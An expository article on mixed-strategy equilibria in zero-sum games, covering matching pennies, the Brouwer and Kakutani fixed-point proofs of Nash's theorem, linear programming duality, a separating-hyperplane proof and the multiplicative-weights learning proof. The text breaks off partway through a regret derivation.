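# Existence of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in Finite and Compact Continuous Two-Player Zero-Sum Games

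## What is an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, and so is chess if both players prefer a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Some very simple games have no equilibrium unless the players can randomise. With randomisation, an equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many strategies and in a large class of games with infinitely many. The theorems that prove this are among the founding results of game theory.

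### Games, strategies and payoffs

Since the two players' payoffs always sum to zero, a single function u describes the game. One player, the maximiser, chooses a strategy x. The other, the minimiser, chooses a strategy y without seeing x and pays the maximiser the amount u(x, y). If this amount is negative, the maximiser pays the minimiser instead. If both players have finitely many strategies, the game is a table of numbers, with a row for each strategy of the maximiser and a column for each strategy of the minimiser.

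A pure strategy is a complete plan of play that involves no chance. Ville (2009), in *Game theory, duality, economic growth*, a translation of a 1983 article, recalled how the French mathematician Émile Borel pictured this. Each player owns a library of manuals, each with instructions for every situation that could come up, and picks one before the match and follows it to the end. Laraki, Renault and Sorin (2019), in *Mathematical Foundations of Game Theory*, similarly compare a strategy to a computer program. On this view, even a long game reduces to a single choice by each player, made independently of the other's.

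A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one manual from it, once, before play begins and independently of the opponent. Suppose the maximiser plays row i with probability xᵢ, the minimiser plays column j with probability yⱼ, and the table shows aᵢⱼ where they cross. Because the draws are independent, that cell comes up with probability xᵢyⱼ, and the expected payoff, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 9*, is

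u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ aᵢⱼ.

A pure strategy is the special case in which one manual has probability 1.

A best response to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that does as well against it as any other. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In a finite game, some pure strategy is therefore always a best response. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used this fact to show that a pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium if and only if every pure strategy that either player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other player's strategy. We can therefore check a proposed equilibrium by testing only the pure deviations, of which there are finitely many.

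Formally, an equilibrium is a pair (x\*, y\*), each a best response to the other, so that for all x and y

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y).

The left inequality means that the maximiser cannot gain by leaving x\*, and the right one that the minimiser cannot gain by leaving y\*. Mathematicians call such a pair a saddle point of u, because the payoff is at a maximum in one direction and at a minimum in the other. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) stress in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that the definition picks out pairs that are stable against individual deviations but does not explain how players would arrive at one.

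### Matching pennies

The standard example of a game without a pure equilibrium is matching pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The maximiser wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, which gives the payoffs in ProofWiki's *Matching Pennies is Strictly Competitive*:

| | Minimiser shows heads | Minimiser shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser shows heads | +1 | −1 |
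| Maximiser shows tails | −1 | +1 |

In matching pennies, the minimiser would gain by turning their coin over when the coins match, and the maximiser would gain by doing so when they differ, so none of the four outcomes is an equilibrium. With pure strategies, the maximiser can guarantee a payoff of only −1, because the minimiser can answer either side of the coin with its opposite. The minimiser can guarantee only that the payoff is at most +1, because the maximiser can match either side. The gap between these two numbers measures the advantage of seeing the other coin first, which would let either player win every round.

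Now let the maximiser show heads with probability p and the minimiser with probability q. The coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the expected payoff simplifies to

u(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

At p = ½ the first factor is zero, so the maximiser gets 0 on average whatever the minimiser does. At q = ½ the minimiser holds the maximiser to 0 in the same way. Mixing evenly on both sides is therefore an equilibrium with payoff 0, and the gap has closed. No other equilibrium exists. If p were above ½, the minimiser's only best response would be to play tails every time, and the maximiser's only best response to that is also tails every time, which contradicts p being above ½. The same reasoning rules out every other uneven mixture. A minimiser who learns that p is ½ gains nothing, as long as the outcome of the draw stays secret.

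The even mixture is safe, but it can earn less than another strategy when the opponent does not mix evenly. Against an opponent who shows heads four times in five, a maximiser who always shows heads earns 0.6 a round on average, while one who mixes evenly still earns 0. Ville (2009), in *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville*, written in 1955, similarly objected that the theory, when applied to chess, shows a perfect player how to play against another perfect player but does not help him take full advantage of an imperfect one.

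### Guarantees, ceilings and the value

The two numbers from matching pennies exist in any zero-sum game. For a strategy x of the maximiser, let g(x) be the lowest payoff that any y can bring about against it. This is what x guarantees. For a strategy y of the minimiser, let c(y) be the highest payoff that any x can obtain against it. This is the ceiling that y imposes. The largest guarantee is the maxmin of the game and the smallest ceiling is its minmax. (An infinite set of numbers may have no largest or smallest member. In that case the least upper bound, or supremum, and the greatest lower bound, or infimum, take their place.)

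The maxmin never exceeds the minmax. Let any x meet any y. The payoff is at least what x guarantees and at most what y allows:

g(x) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ c(y).

So every guarantee is at or below every ceiling, and the largest guarantee (the maxmin) cannot exceed the smallest ceiling (the minmax). The argument places no conditions on the game. *Minimax theorems*, a set of University of Michigan course notes, interprets the inequality in terms of who moves first. The maxmin is the result when the maximiser must announce a strategy first and the minimiser then replies, and the minmax is the result when the order is reversed. Moving second is therefore never a disadvantage, and in many games, surprisingly, the order makes no difference.

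Here is a game where it doesn't help even in pure strategies, from the lecture notes *Strictly Competitive Games*, with the guarantees and ceilings added at the margins:

| | L | M | R | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling | 6 | 3 | 5 | |

The largest guarantee, attained by T, and the smallest ceiling, attained by M, are both 3, and (T, M) is an equilibrium. In general, a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when its maxmin equals its minmax and the players have strategies that attain them.

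To prove it, suppose first that (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium. No y brings the payoff against x\* below u(x\*, y\*), so g(x\*) = u(x\*, y\*). No x brings the payoff against y\* above u(x\*, y\*), so c(y\*) = u(x\*, y\*) as well. The maxmin is at least g(x\*) and the minmax is at most c(y\*), so the maxmin is at least u(x\*, y\*) and the minmax is at most u(x\*, y\*). Since the minmax is never smaller than the maxmin, both equal u(x\*, y\*), and x\* and y\* attain them.

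For the converse, suppose that the maxmin and the minmax both equal v, that x\* guarantees v, and that y\* imposes the ceiling v. Then

v = g(x\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ c(y\*) = v,

so u(x\*, y\*) = v. Any other y yields at least v against x\*, and any other x yields at most v against y\*. That is the definition of an equilibrium. The existence of equilibria in finite zero-sum games and the equality of maxmin and minmax in mixed strategies are thus one and the same fact, as Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, remarked when he introduced the more general concept.

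When the maxmin and the minmax are equal, that number is the value of the game. Matching pennies has value 0 in mixed strategies and no value in pure ones.

The requirement that the players attain the value matters only in infinite games. Suppose the maximiser chooses a number x in [0, 1) and receives x from the minimiser, who has no choice to make. The maximiser can guarantee any payoff below 1, but not 1 itself, so the value is 1 and is not attained. The game has no equilibrium because the maximiser could always do better by choosing a slightly larger number.

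Such a game does have approximate equilibria. An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, and naming 0.99 is one with ε = 0.01. In general, a game with bounded payoffs has a value exactly when it has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. If the value v exists, some x guarantees at least v − ε/2 and some y imposes a ceiling of at most v + ε/2. The payoff from x and y lies between these bounds, and so does the payoff after any profitable deviation, so no deviation gains more than ε. Conversely, if (x, y) is an ε-equilibrium, then c(y) and g(x) differ by at most 2ε. If such a pair exists for every positive ε, the gap between the lowest ceiling and the highest guarantee is zero, so the game has a value.

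The exploitability of a single strategy is the amount that a best-responding opponent gains against it, measured from the value of the game. In matching pennies, a maximiser who shows heads with probability 0.6 loses 0.2 a round on average to an opponent who always shows tails. The value is 0, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.2. When a game has a value, strategies that attain the maxmin or the minmax have exploitability zero and are called optimal.

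### Several equilibria, one payoff

A zero-sum game can have many equilibria. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a children's version of matching pennies in which each player holds up between one and five fingers and the parity of the sum decides the winner. Any strategy that shows an odd number with probability 1/2 is optimal, such as mixing evenly between one finger and two, or between three and four.

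It makes no difference which of them the players settle on. Let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two equilibria of a zero-sum game. Applying the best-response property four times, alternately for the maximiser and the minimiser, gives

u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₂) ≥ u(x₁, y₁).

The chain begins and ends with the same term, so all its terms are equal and both equilibria have the same payoff. The pair (x₁, y₂) is also an equilibrium. Against y₂, no strategy gives a payoff above u(x₂, y₂), and x₁ gives exactly that payoff. Against x₁, no strategy gives a payoff below u(x₁, y₁), and y₂ gives exactly that payoff. The same argument shows that (x₂, y₁) is an equilibrium. Game theorists call this property interchangeability.

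Outside zero-sum games, equilibria can have different payoffs, and combining strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. In one of Nash's examples, two players each receive 1 if they choose the same option and −10 if they choose different ones. Both choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the second, but if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both receive −10. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, and each receives −4.5 on average.

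In games that are not zero-sum, cautious choices can also fail to form an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of two people who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, and who each get a small consolation for going to their own favourite. If both choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, they go to different concerts, although either would gain by joining the other. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, because any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. Each player can therefore work out an optimal strategy alone, without guessing which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

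### Compact, continuous and convex

The existence theorems for larger games put conditions on the strategy sets and the payoff, and three words recur in them.

A set is compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, form a compact set. Without the endpoint 1, the set is not compact, because the sequence ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on converges to 1, which is not in the set. The strategy set in the number-naming game above is this set without 1, and the game has no equilibrium because that endpoint is missing.

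A payoff is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that when x and y approach a limit, u(x, y) approaches the payoff at that limit. The expected payoff in matching pennies is continuous, and a change of 0.01 in p never moves it by more than 0.02. The payoff does jump in another game from Osborne and Rubinstein, where two sellers choose spots on a street of length 1, customers are spread evenly, and each customer goes to the nearer seller. If the rival stands at 0.3, a seller just to the left of that point gets about 30 percent of the customers, one at exactly the same point gets half, and one just to the right gets about 70 percent. Subtracting one half from each seller's share makes the game zero-sum. It still has an equilibrium, with both sellers in the middle of the street, so continuity helps to guarantee an equilibrium but isn't always necessary.

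A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In matching pennies, p can take any value from 0 to 1, and these values form a convex set. The set containing only the pure strategies, p = 0 and p = 1, is not convex because it leaves out the values between them, including the value of p in the game's only equilibrium.

In a finite game, each player's mixed strategies form a compact, convex set, and the expected payoff is continuous. A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum and minimum, so one player has a mixed strategy that attains the maxmin and the other has one that attains the minmax. The remaining question is whether these two values are equal.

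### Results from 1928 to 1952

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* traces the history of this result. In 1938 Ville extended the theorem to zero-sum games with continuous sets of strategies. Nash's papers of 1950 and 1951 covered finite games with any number of players, zero-sum or not. Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952) covered games with any finite number of players, compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs.

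## Why does every finite game have a mixed equilibrium?

By Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies per player has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, even if the payoffs don't sum to zero. If the game has two players and is zero-sum, the existence of this equilibrium implies that the maxmin equals the minmax.

Nash's 1951 proof uses a continuous rule that turns any pair of mixed strategies into a pair of mixed strategies. The rule leaves a pair unchanged exactly when that pair is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one pair stays unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

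### Brouwer's theorem

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex subset of finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. Without convexity, a fixed point may not exist, since a quarter turn of a circle (the curve without its interior) moves every point. The same is true without compactness, since the map that sends x to (x + 1)/2 takes [0, 1) into itself, but its only fixed point is 1, which is not in the set.

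The theorem is easy to prove on a line segment. If f is a continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself, then f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The difference f(x) − x starts at or above zero and ends at or below it, so it equals zero somewhere in the interval. This argument doesn't work in a triangle, where a point can move in any direction, so the proof uses a counting argument known as Sperner's lemma instead.

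Each point x of a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, with nonnegative weights x₁, x₂ and x₃ that sum to 1. These triples are also the mixed strategies of a player with three pure strategies. Let f be a continuous map of the triangle into itself. We cut the triangle into small triangles that meet edge to edge, and give each vertex x of this division a colour i for which xᵢ is positive and f(x)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ. Such an i exists, because otherwise all the positive coordinates would grow and the coordinates of f(x) would sum to more than 1. Each corner i gets colour i, and a vertex on a side of the original triangle gets the colour of one of that side's ends, because its weight on the opposite corner is zero.

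Under these conditions some small triangle has all three colours. We call an edge of a small triangle a door if its ends have colours 1 and 2. On the boundary of the big triangle, doors can lie only on the side between corners 1 and 2. Along that side the colour starts at 1 and ends at 2, so it changes an odd number of times, and the number of boundary doors is odd. If we add up the number of doors of each small triangle, we count each interior door twice and each boundary door once, so the total is odd. A three-coloured triangle has exactly one door, and any other triangle has two or none. The total can be odd only if the number of three-coloured triangles is odd, so there is at least one.

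We repeat this with finer and finer divisions. Because the big triangle is compact, some sequence of the three-coloured triangles converges to a single point z. Each of them has a vertex of colour 1, at which the first coordinate does not grow under f, and by continuity the same holds at z. The other two colours give the same result for the other two coordinates, so f(z)ᵢ ≤ zᵢ for every i. The coordinates of z and of f(z) both sum to 1, so none of these inequalities can be strict, and f(z) = z.

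The same argument works in any number of dimensions, with a simplex (a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on) in place of the triangle. A door is then a face with every colour but the last. Games need one more step, because a pair of mixed strategies is a point in a product of two simplices, one for each player. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, place this product inside a larger simplex and construct a continuous projection back onto it. Given a continuous map f from the product to itself, they project a point of the large simplex onto the product, apply f and put the result back into the large simplex. This combined map has a fixed point, and its projection is a fixed point of f. They checked their proof in the proof language Lean. It takes 4,768 lines to get from counting doors to Nash's theorem, and it uses a related theorem by the economist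 Herbert Scarf in place of Sperner's lemma.

### Nash's map

Take any pair of mixed strategies (x, y) in a finite zero-sum game. Write u(i, y) for the expected payoff when the maximiser plays row i against y, and u(x, j) for the payoff when the minimiser plays column j against x. The maximiser's gain from switching to row i, or zero if the switch would not help, is

rᵢ = max(0, u(i, y) − u(x, y)).

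The minimiser gains when the payoff falls, so the gain from switching to column j is

sⱼ = max(0, u(x, y) − u(x, j)).

Nash's map adds each gain to the current probability of that pure strategy and then rescales, so that each player's probabilities again sum to 1:

xᵢ′ = (xᵢ + rᵢ) / (1 + Σₖ rₖ),  yⱼ′ = (yⱼ + sⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ sₖ).

With more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, the same formula applies to each player, using that player's own payoff.

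The map satisfies the conditions of Brouwer's theorem, so it has a fixed point. The players mix independently, so the pairs (x, y) form a product of two simplices, which is compact and convex. Independence also makes the payoff a sum of products xᵢyⱼaᵢⱼ, which is continuous because there are finitely many strategies. The map's other operations, taking the larger of a continuous quantity and zero and dividing by a continuous quantity that is never below 1, preserve continuity.

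We still need to show that the fixed points are exactly the equilibria. Every equilibrium is a fixed point because no switch helps either player, so all the gains are zero and the formula returns the same pair.

For the other direction, suppose that the map leaves (x, y) unchanged. The expected payoff is linear in the maximiser's own mixture, which means that u(x, y) is the average of the payoffs u(i, y), weighted by the probabilities xᵢ. The rows in use cannot all do better than their own average. So some row i has positive probability and u(i, y) ≤ u(x, y), which makes its gain rᵢ zero. For this row the fixed-point equation reads

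xᵢ = xᵢ / (1 + Σₖ rₖ).

Since xᵢ is positive, the denominator must be 1, and every gain rₖ is zero. No row improves on x, so no mixture of rows does either. The same reasoning applies to the minimiser, so (x, y) is an equilibrium.

Nash's rule adds each strategy's gain to its probability and then rescales, so an unused strategy with a positive gain gets a positive probability. A simpler-looking rule would multiply each probability by the payoff of its strategy and then rescale, as the replicator equation of evolutionary biology does. Under that rule, an unused strategy would stay unused because its probability of zero would be multiplied by its payoff. Every pure pair would therefore be a fixed point, even if it were not an equilibrium.

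Nash also used this map to show that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the pure strategies that leaves the game unchanged. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock can become paper, paper become scissors and scissors become rock for both players. The map's formula does not depend on the labels, so it sends pairs of mixed strategies that are unchanged by every symmetry to pairs of the same kind. These pairs form a compact, convex set, so Brouwer's theorem gives an equilibrium among them. In rock-paper-scissors, the only such pair is the one in which both players choose each option with probability 1/3, so it must be an equilibrium, and there is no need to calculate payoffs.

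### Repeating the map in matching pennies

Suppose both players of matching pennies show heads with certainty. The maximiser, who wins when the coins match, cannot improve. The minimiser would turn a loss of 1 into a win of 1 by switching to tails, a gain of 2. The map leaves the maximiser's probabilities for heads and tails at (1, 0) and changes the minimiser's from (1, 0) to

((1 + 0)/3, (0 + 2)/3) = (1/3, 2/3).

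A best-responding minimiser would have moved all the way to tails. Nash's map moves the minimiser only part of the way, and by less as the possible gain shrinks. Best responses are not continuous, since they jump between heads and tails as soon as the opponent's mixture crosses ½.

After this first step the maximiser still shows heads while the minimiser mostly shows tails, so both now gain 2/3 from tails. The second step takes the probabilities of heads to 3/5 for the maximiser and 1/5 for the minimiser. One might expect further steps to close in on the equilibrium, where both are ½. They don't. The pair instead approaches a cycle of eight, listed here with the maximiser's probability of heads first:

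(3/4, 1/2), (3/4, 1/3), (1/2, 1/4), (1/3, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2), (1/4, 2/3), (1/2, 3/4), (2/3, 3/4).

The next step returns to (3/4, 1/2). At every point of the cycle, one player is 1/4 away from the equilibrium mixture. Hofbauer's lecture slides, *Game Dynamics*, credit the eight-step cycle to the economist Robert Becker and his co-authors. The slides use payoffs of 1 and 0 and double the gains, which produces the same map. *Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) sorts two-player games with two strategies each into three classes by how the map behaves when repeated. Matching pennies belongs to one class. In another, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, a player has one strategy that is best whatever the opponent does. Kitchens (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, calls the map's behaviour in that class trivial.

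Smaller steps reduce the problem in matching pennies without removing it. If we multiply all the gains by a small number h before adding them, the pair settles on a closed curve around the equilibrium, and Hofbauer reports that the curve's radius is roughly proportional to h. The pair reaches the equilibrium only in the limit of continuous time, when the steps become infinitely small and frequent. The mathematician George Brown and von Neumann studied this continuous version in 1950 and proved that it converges in symmetric zero-sum games. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, suggests that their work may have inspired Nash's map, since Nash submitted his paper after a summer at the RAND Corporation, where Brown worked. He also notes there that the map itself, in discrete steps, can behave chaotically even with two strategies.

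This is consistent with Nash's argument. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point, but it implies nothing about where other points go. For example, a quarter turn of a disc fixes the centre, and repeating the turn moves every other point around the centre without bringing it any closer.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, showed a limit on using one rule both to prove existence and to lead the players to an equilibrium when games need not be zero-sum. They constructed a variant of rock-paper-scissors, with three strategies for each player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. They proved that no continuous rule without memory or chance converges to exactly this set of equilibria from every starting point. Their definition of convergence is demanding, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity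 of Learning Nash Equilibria*. Under a weaker definition, the rule "move in a straight line towards a particular equilibrium" succeeds in every game, but nobody can apply it without first finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues know of no rule that is both easy to compute at each step and certain to reach an equilibrium in every finite game.

### Kakutani's theorem and the 1950 proof

A year earlier, Nash had published a shorter proof that works directly with best responses. Because a player can have many best responses, the proof needs a fixed-point theorem for maps that assign a set to each point. A fixed point of such a map is a point that belongs to the set assigned to it. Shizuo Kakutani had proved a suitable theorem in 1941 to simplify von Neumann's proofs (Park, 2011, *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory*).

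Let S be a nonempty, compact, convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let φ assign to each point z of S a subset φ(z) of S. By Kakutani's theorem, φ has a fixed point if every φ(z) is nonempty and convex and if φ has a closed graph. The last condition means that limits preserve membership: if zₙ converges to z, wₙ converges to w, and each wₙ belongs to φ(zₙ), then w belongs to φ(z). (Glicksberg's version of 1952 also covers infinite-dimensional spaces.)

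The theorem follows from Brouwer's, and the derivation shows where each condition is used. Let S be a triangle again, and cut it into small triangles. At each vertex v, choose any point of φ(v), which is possible because φ(v) is nonempty. Within each small triangle, send each weighted average of the three vertices to the same weighted average of their chosen points. This defines an ordinary continuous map, which has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

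We now make the division finer and finer. By compactness, we can pick a sequence of these divisions along which the fixed points converge to some z, and the chosen points and the weights converge too. The three vertices around each fixed point also converge to z. Because φ has a closed graph, the limits of the three chosen points all belong to φ(z). Since z is a weighted average of those limits and φ(z) is convex, z belongs to φ(z).

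To apply the theorem to a game, let φ(x, y) be the set of all pairs (x′, y′) in which x′ is a best response to y and y′ is a best response to x. Economists call φ the best-response correspondence. Nash said that such a pair (x′, y′) "counters" (x, y). An equilibrium is a pair that counters itself, so it is a fixed point of φ. The map φ satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem for the following reasons.

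- **Nonempty.** Because the rows are finite in number, one of them is always a best response to a given y. Nash's note leaves this step unsaid. With infinitely many strategies it can fail, as in the game of naming a number below 1.
- **Convex.** Suppose that x′ and x″ both earn the highest possible payoff m against y. Because the expected payoff is linear in the maximiser's own mixture, playing x′ with probability t and x″ with probability 1 − t earns tm + (1 − t)m = m. Every mixture of best responses is itself a best response.
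- **Closed graph.** Suppose that yₙ converges to y, that xₙ′ converges to x′, and that each xₙ′ is a best response to yₙ. Then u(xₙ′, yₙ) ≥ u(x, yₙ) for every x. Independent mixing makes the payoff a finite sum of products of probabilities, which is continuous, so in the limit u(x′, y) ≥ u(x, y) for every x. Hence x′ is a best response to y.

The minimiser's best responses meet the same conditions with the inequalities reversed. In matching pennies, every mixture is a best response to an opponent who mixes evenly. The best-response map therefore sends (½, ½) to the set of all pairs, which contains (½, ½), so this pair is a fixed point. If players could only reply with pure strategies, the set of best responses to an even mixture would contain heads and tails but none of the mixtures between them. The set would no longer be convex, and no fixed point would exist.

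Nash thanked David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem, but in 1951 he called his new proof, which needs only Brouwer's theorem, a considerable improvement. Hofbauer describes an intermediate version from Nash's unpublished 1950 thesis. In it, each player spreads probability over the pure strategies whose payoffs are within a small ε of the best available, with more weight on the better ones. This approximate response is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point for every positive ε. As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of these fixed points converges to an equilibrium.

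None of the three proofs assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss. Mathematicians have used that assumption to prove the zero-sum case without a fixed-point theorem.

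## Does the zero-sum case need a fixed-point theorem?

It does not. Von Neumann's own proof of 1928 was topological, but Ville found an elementary one ten years later, and according to Simons (1995), in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, it is Ville's proof that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented in their book on game theory. The theorem states that for every finite table of payoffs

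maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y),

where x and y range over the players' mixed strategies. Some proofs use the geometry of convex sets, and another follows two players who learn from experience.

### Two linear programs

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each player's search for an optimal strategy has this form. Since some pure strategy is always a best response, a mixed strategy x guarantees its lowest payoff against any single column. The maximiser therefore solves this program:

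maximise v subject to Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and all xᵢ ≥ 0.

The minimiser wants the lowest ceiling on the rows:

minimise w subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ w for every row i, Σⱼ yⱼ = 1 and all yⱼ ≥ 0.

The best v is the maxmin and the best w is the minmax. Take this game:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | −1 |
| Second row | −2 | 1 |

In the game whose payoff matrix has rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), the pure-strategy maxmin is −1 and the minmax is 1. If the maximiser plays the first row with probability p, the expected payoff is 5p − 2 against the first column and 1 − 2p against the second. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of them is largest where they are equal, at p = 3/7, and both are then 1/7. If the minimiser plays the first column with probability q, the expected payoff is 4q − 1 against the first row and 1 − 3q against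 the second. The larger of these is smallest at q = 2/7, where both are 1/7, so the value of the game is 1/7.

The minimiser's solution also proves that the maximiser cannot do better. The maximiser's constraints are 5p − 2 ≥ v and 1 − 2p ≥ v. If we multiply the first by 2/7 and the second by 5/7 and add them, p cancels and 1/7 ≥ v remains. Any mixed strategy of the minimiser gives an upper bound on v in this way. Finding the lowest such bound is the minimiser's program, which is the linear programming dual of the maximiser's.

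By the strong duality theorem, a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value if both are feasible. Both are feasible here, because any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints with v low enough in one program and w high enough in the other. The maxmin therefore equals the minmax. No step involves a fixed point, including the proof of strong duality, which follows from Farkas's lemma. By that lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1.

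*Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives the history of this argument. In October 1947 George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, explained his ideas to von Neumann, who replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his minimax theorem. Textbooks often repeat the claim of equivalence. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), for instance, says that each theorem implies the other "via simple reduction" and leaves the harder direction, deriving duality from the minimax theorem, as an exercise. That direction is less simple than this suggests. Dantzig's 1951 proof turns a linear program into a game, but some optimal strategies of that game give no information about the program, a gap that Dantzig acknowledged. Ilan Adler closed it in 2013, and von Stengel gives a more direct repair. The gap does not affect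 the proof of the minimax theorem, which needs only the easier direction, from duality to minimax.

### A separating hyperplane

We can also prove the theorem without citing duality. For each mixed strategy y of the minimiser, the expected payoffs of the m rows against y form a point in m-dimensional space. The set S of all such points is compact and convex. If c is any number below the minmax, then for every y some row has an expected payoff greater than c, so S does not meet the set Q of points whose coordinates are all at most c.

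Since S is compact and Q is closed, there are a point s of S and a point z of Q that are as close together as possible. Let d = s − z be the arrow from z to s. If some point of S lay further back along d than s does, we could move from s a little way towards it and get closer to z. Likewise, no point of Q lies further forward than z. In terms of the dot product, for all s′ in S and z′ in Q,

d·s′ ≥ d·s > d·z ≥ d·z′.

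A hyperplane at right angles to d, halfway between s and z, thus separates the two sets.

No coordinate of d is negative, since otherwise we could lower the matching coordinate of z′ indefinitely without leaving Q, and d·z′ would grow without limit. We can therefore divide d by the sum of its coordinates to get a mixed strategy x for the maximiser. The point (c, …, c) belongs to Q, and x·(c, …, c) = c, so u(x, y) > c for every y. For any c below the minmax, then, the maximiser can guarantee more than c, so the maxmin is at least the minmax. Since the maxmin is never larger than the minmax, they are equal.

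In the game above, S is the line segment from (3, −2) to (−1, 1). For c = 0, the closest points of S and Q are (0.12, 0.16) and the origin. Rescaling the vector from the origin to (0.12, 0.16) so that its entries sum to 1 gives (3/7, 4/7), the maximiser's optimal strategy. In larger games, the strategy found this way guarantees more than c but need not be optimal.

Von Stengel thinks Lynn Loomis's half-page proof should be the standard one in textbooks. It works by induction on the number of rows and columns, starting from a table with a single entry. Let x be a strategy that guarantees the maximiser at least the maxmin v, and let y be a strategy that holds the maximiser to at most the minmax w. If every row gives exactly w against y, then u(x, y) = w, and if every column gives exactly v against x, then u(x, y) = v. If both hold, v = w. Otherwise, suppose that row k gives less than w against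 y (the argument for a column is similar). By induction, the game without row k has a value v′, and v′ ≤ v because losing a row cannot help the maximiser. If v′ were below w, the minimiser could mix a little of an optimal strategy for the smaller game into y. That would bring every remaining row below w, and row k would stay below w if the change were small enough, so w would not be the minmax. Hence w ≤ v′ ≤ v ≤ w, so v = w.

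### A proof from learning

In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) derived the theorem from an algorithm that learns a game by playing it repeatedly. In the version below, both players learn.

They play the same game T times. In round t they use the mixed strategies xᵗ and yᵗ, where t is a label and not a power. After each round, each learner finds out what every pure strategy would have earned against the opponent's mixture. A learner's regret is the difference between what the best single pure strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved over all T rounds and what the learner did achieve. For the maximiser and the minimiser respectively, it is

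R₁ = maxᵢ Σₜ u(i, yᵗ) − Σₜ u(xᵗ, yᵗ),

R₂ = Σₜ u(xᵗ, yᵗ) − minⱼ Σₜ u(xᵗ, j).

The multiplicative-weights rule keeps regret low. Each learner gives every pure strategy an initial weight of 1 and plays each strategy with probability proportional to its current weight. After round t, the maximiser multiplies the weight of row i by 1 + ηu(i, yᵗ), and the minimiser multiplies the weight of column j by 1 − ηu(xᵗ, j). The step size η is positive and at most ½. The payoffs must lie between −1 and 1, which we can arrange by dividing them all by the largest absolute value in the table.

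In the 2 by 2 game, we divide the payoffs by 3 and take η = ½. Both learners begin with even mixtures, so the expected payoff is 1/3 for the first row and −1/6 for the second. The rows' weights become 7/6 and 11/12, and the maximiser plays the first row with probability 0.56 in the second round. The minimiser's expected loss is 1/6 for the first column and 0 for the second, so the first column's probability falls to about 0.48.

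Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, show that a learner with n pure strategies has a regret of at most

ηT + (ln n)/η.

With η = √((ln n)/T), this bound is 2√(T ln n), so the regret per round tends to zero as T grows. (We need T ≥ 4 ln n so that η ≤ ½.) The bound holds against any opponent, even one who knows the learner's mixture in advance.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, which starts at n. In each round the maximiser's sum grows by the factor 1 + ηu(xᵗ, yᵗ), which is at most e to the power ηu(xᵗ, yᵗ). If G is the maximiser's total payoff, the logarithm of the final sum is therefore at most ln n + ηG. Let Gᵢ be the total that row i would have earned. Because ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z between −½ and ½, the logarithm of row i's final weight is at least ηGᵢ − η²T. A single weight cannot exceed the sum, so

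ηGᵢ − η²T ≤ ln n + ηG.

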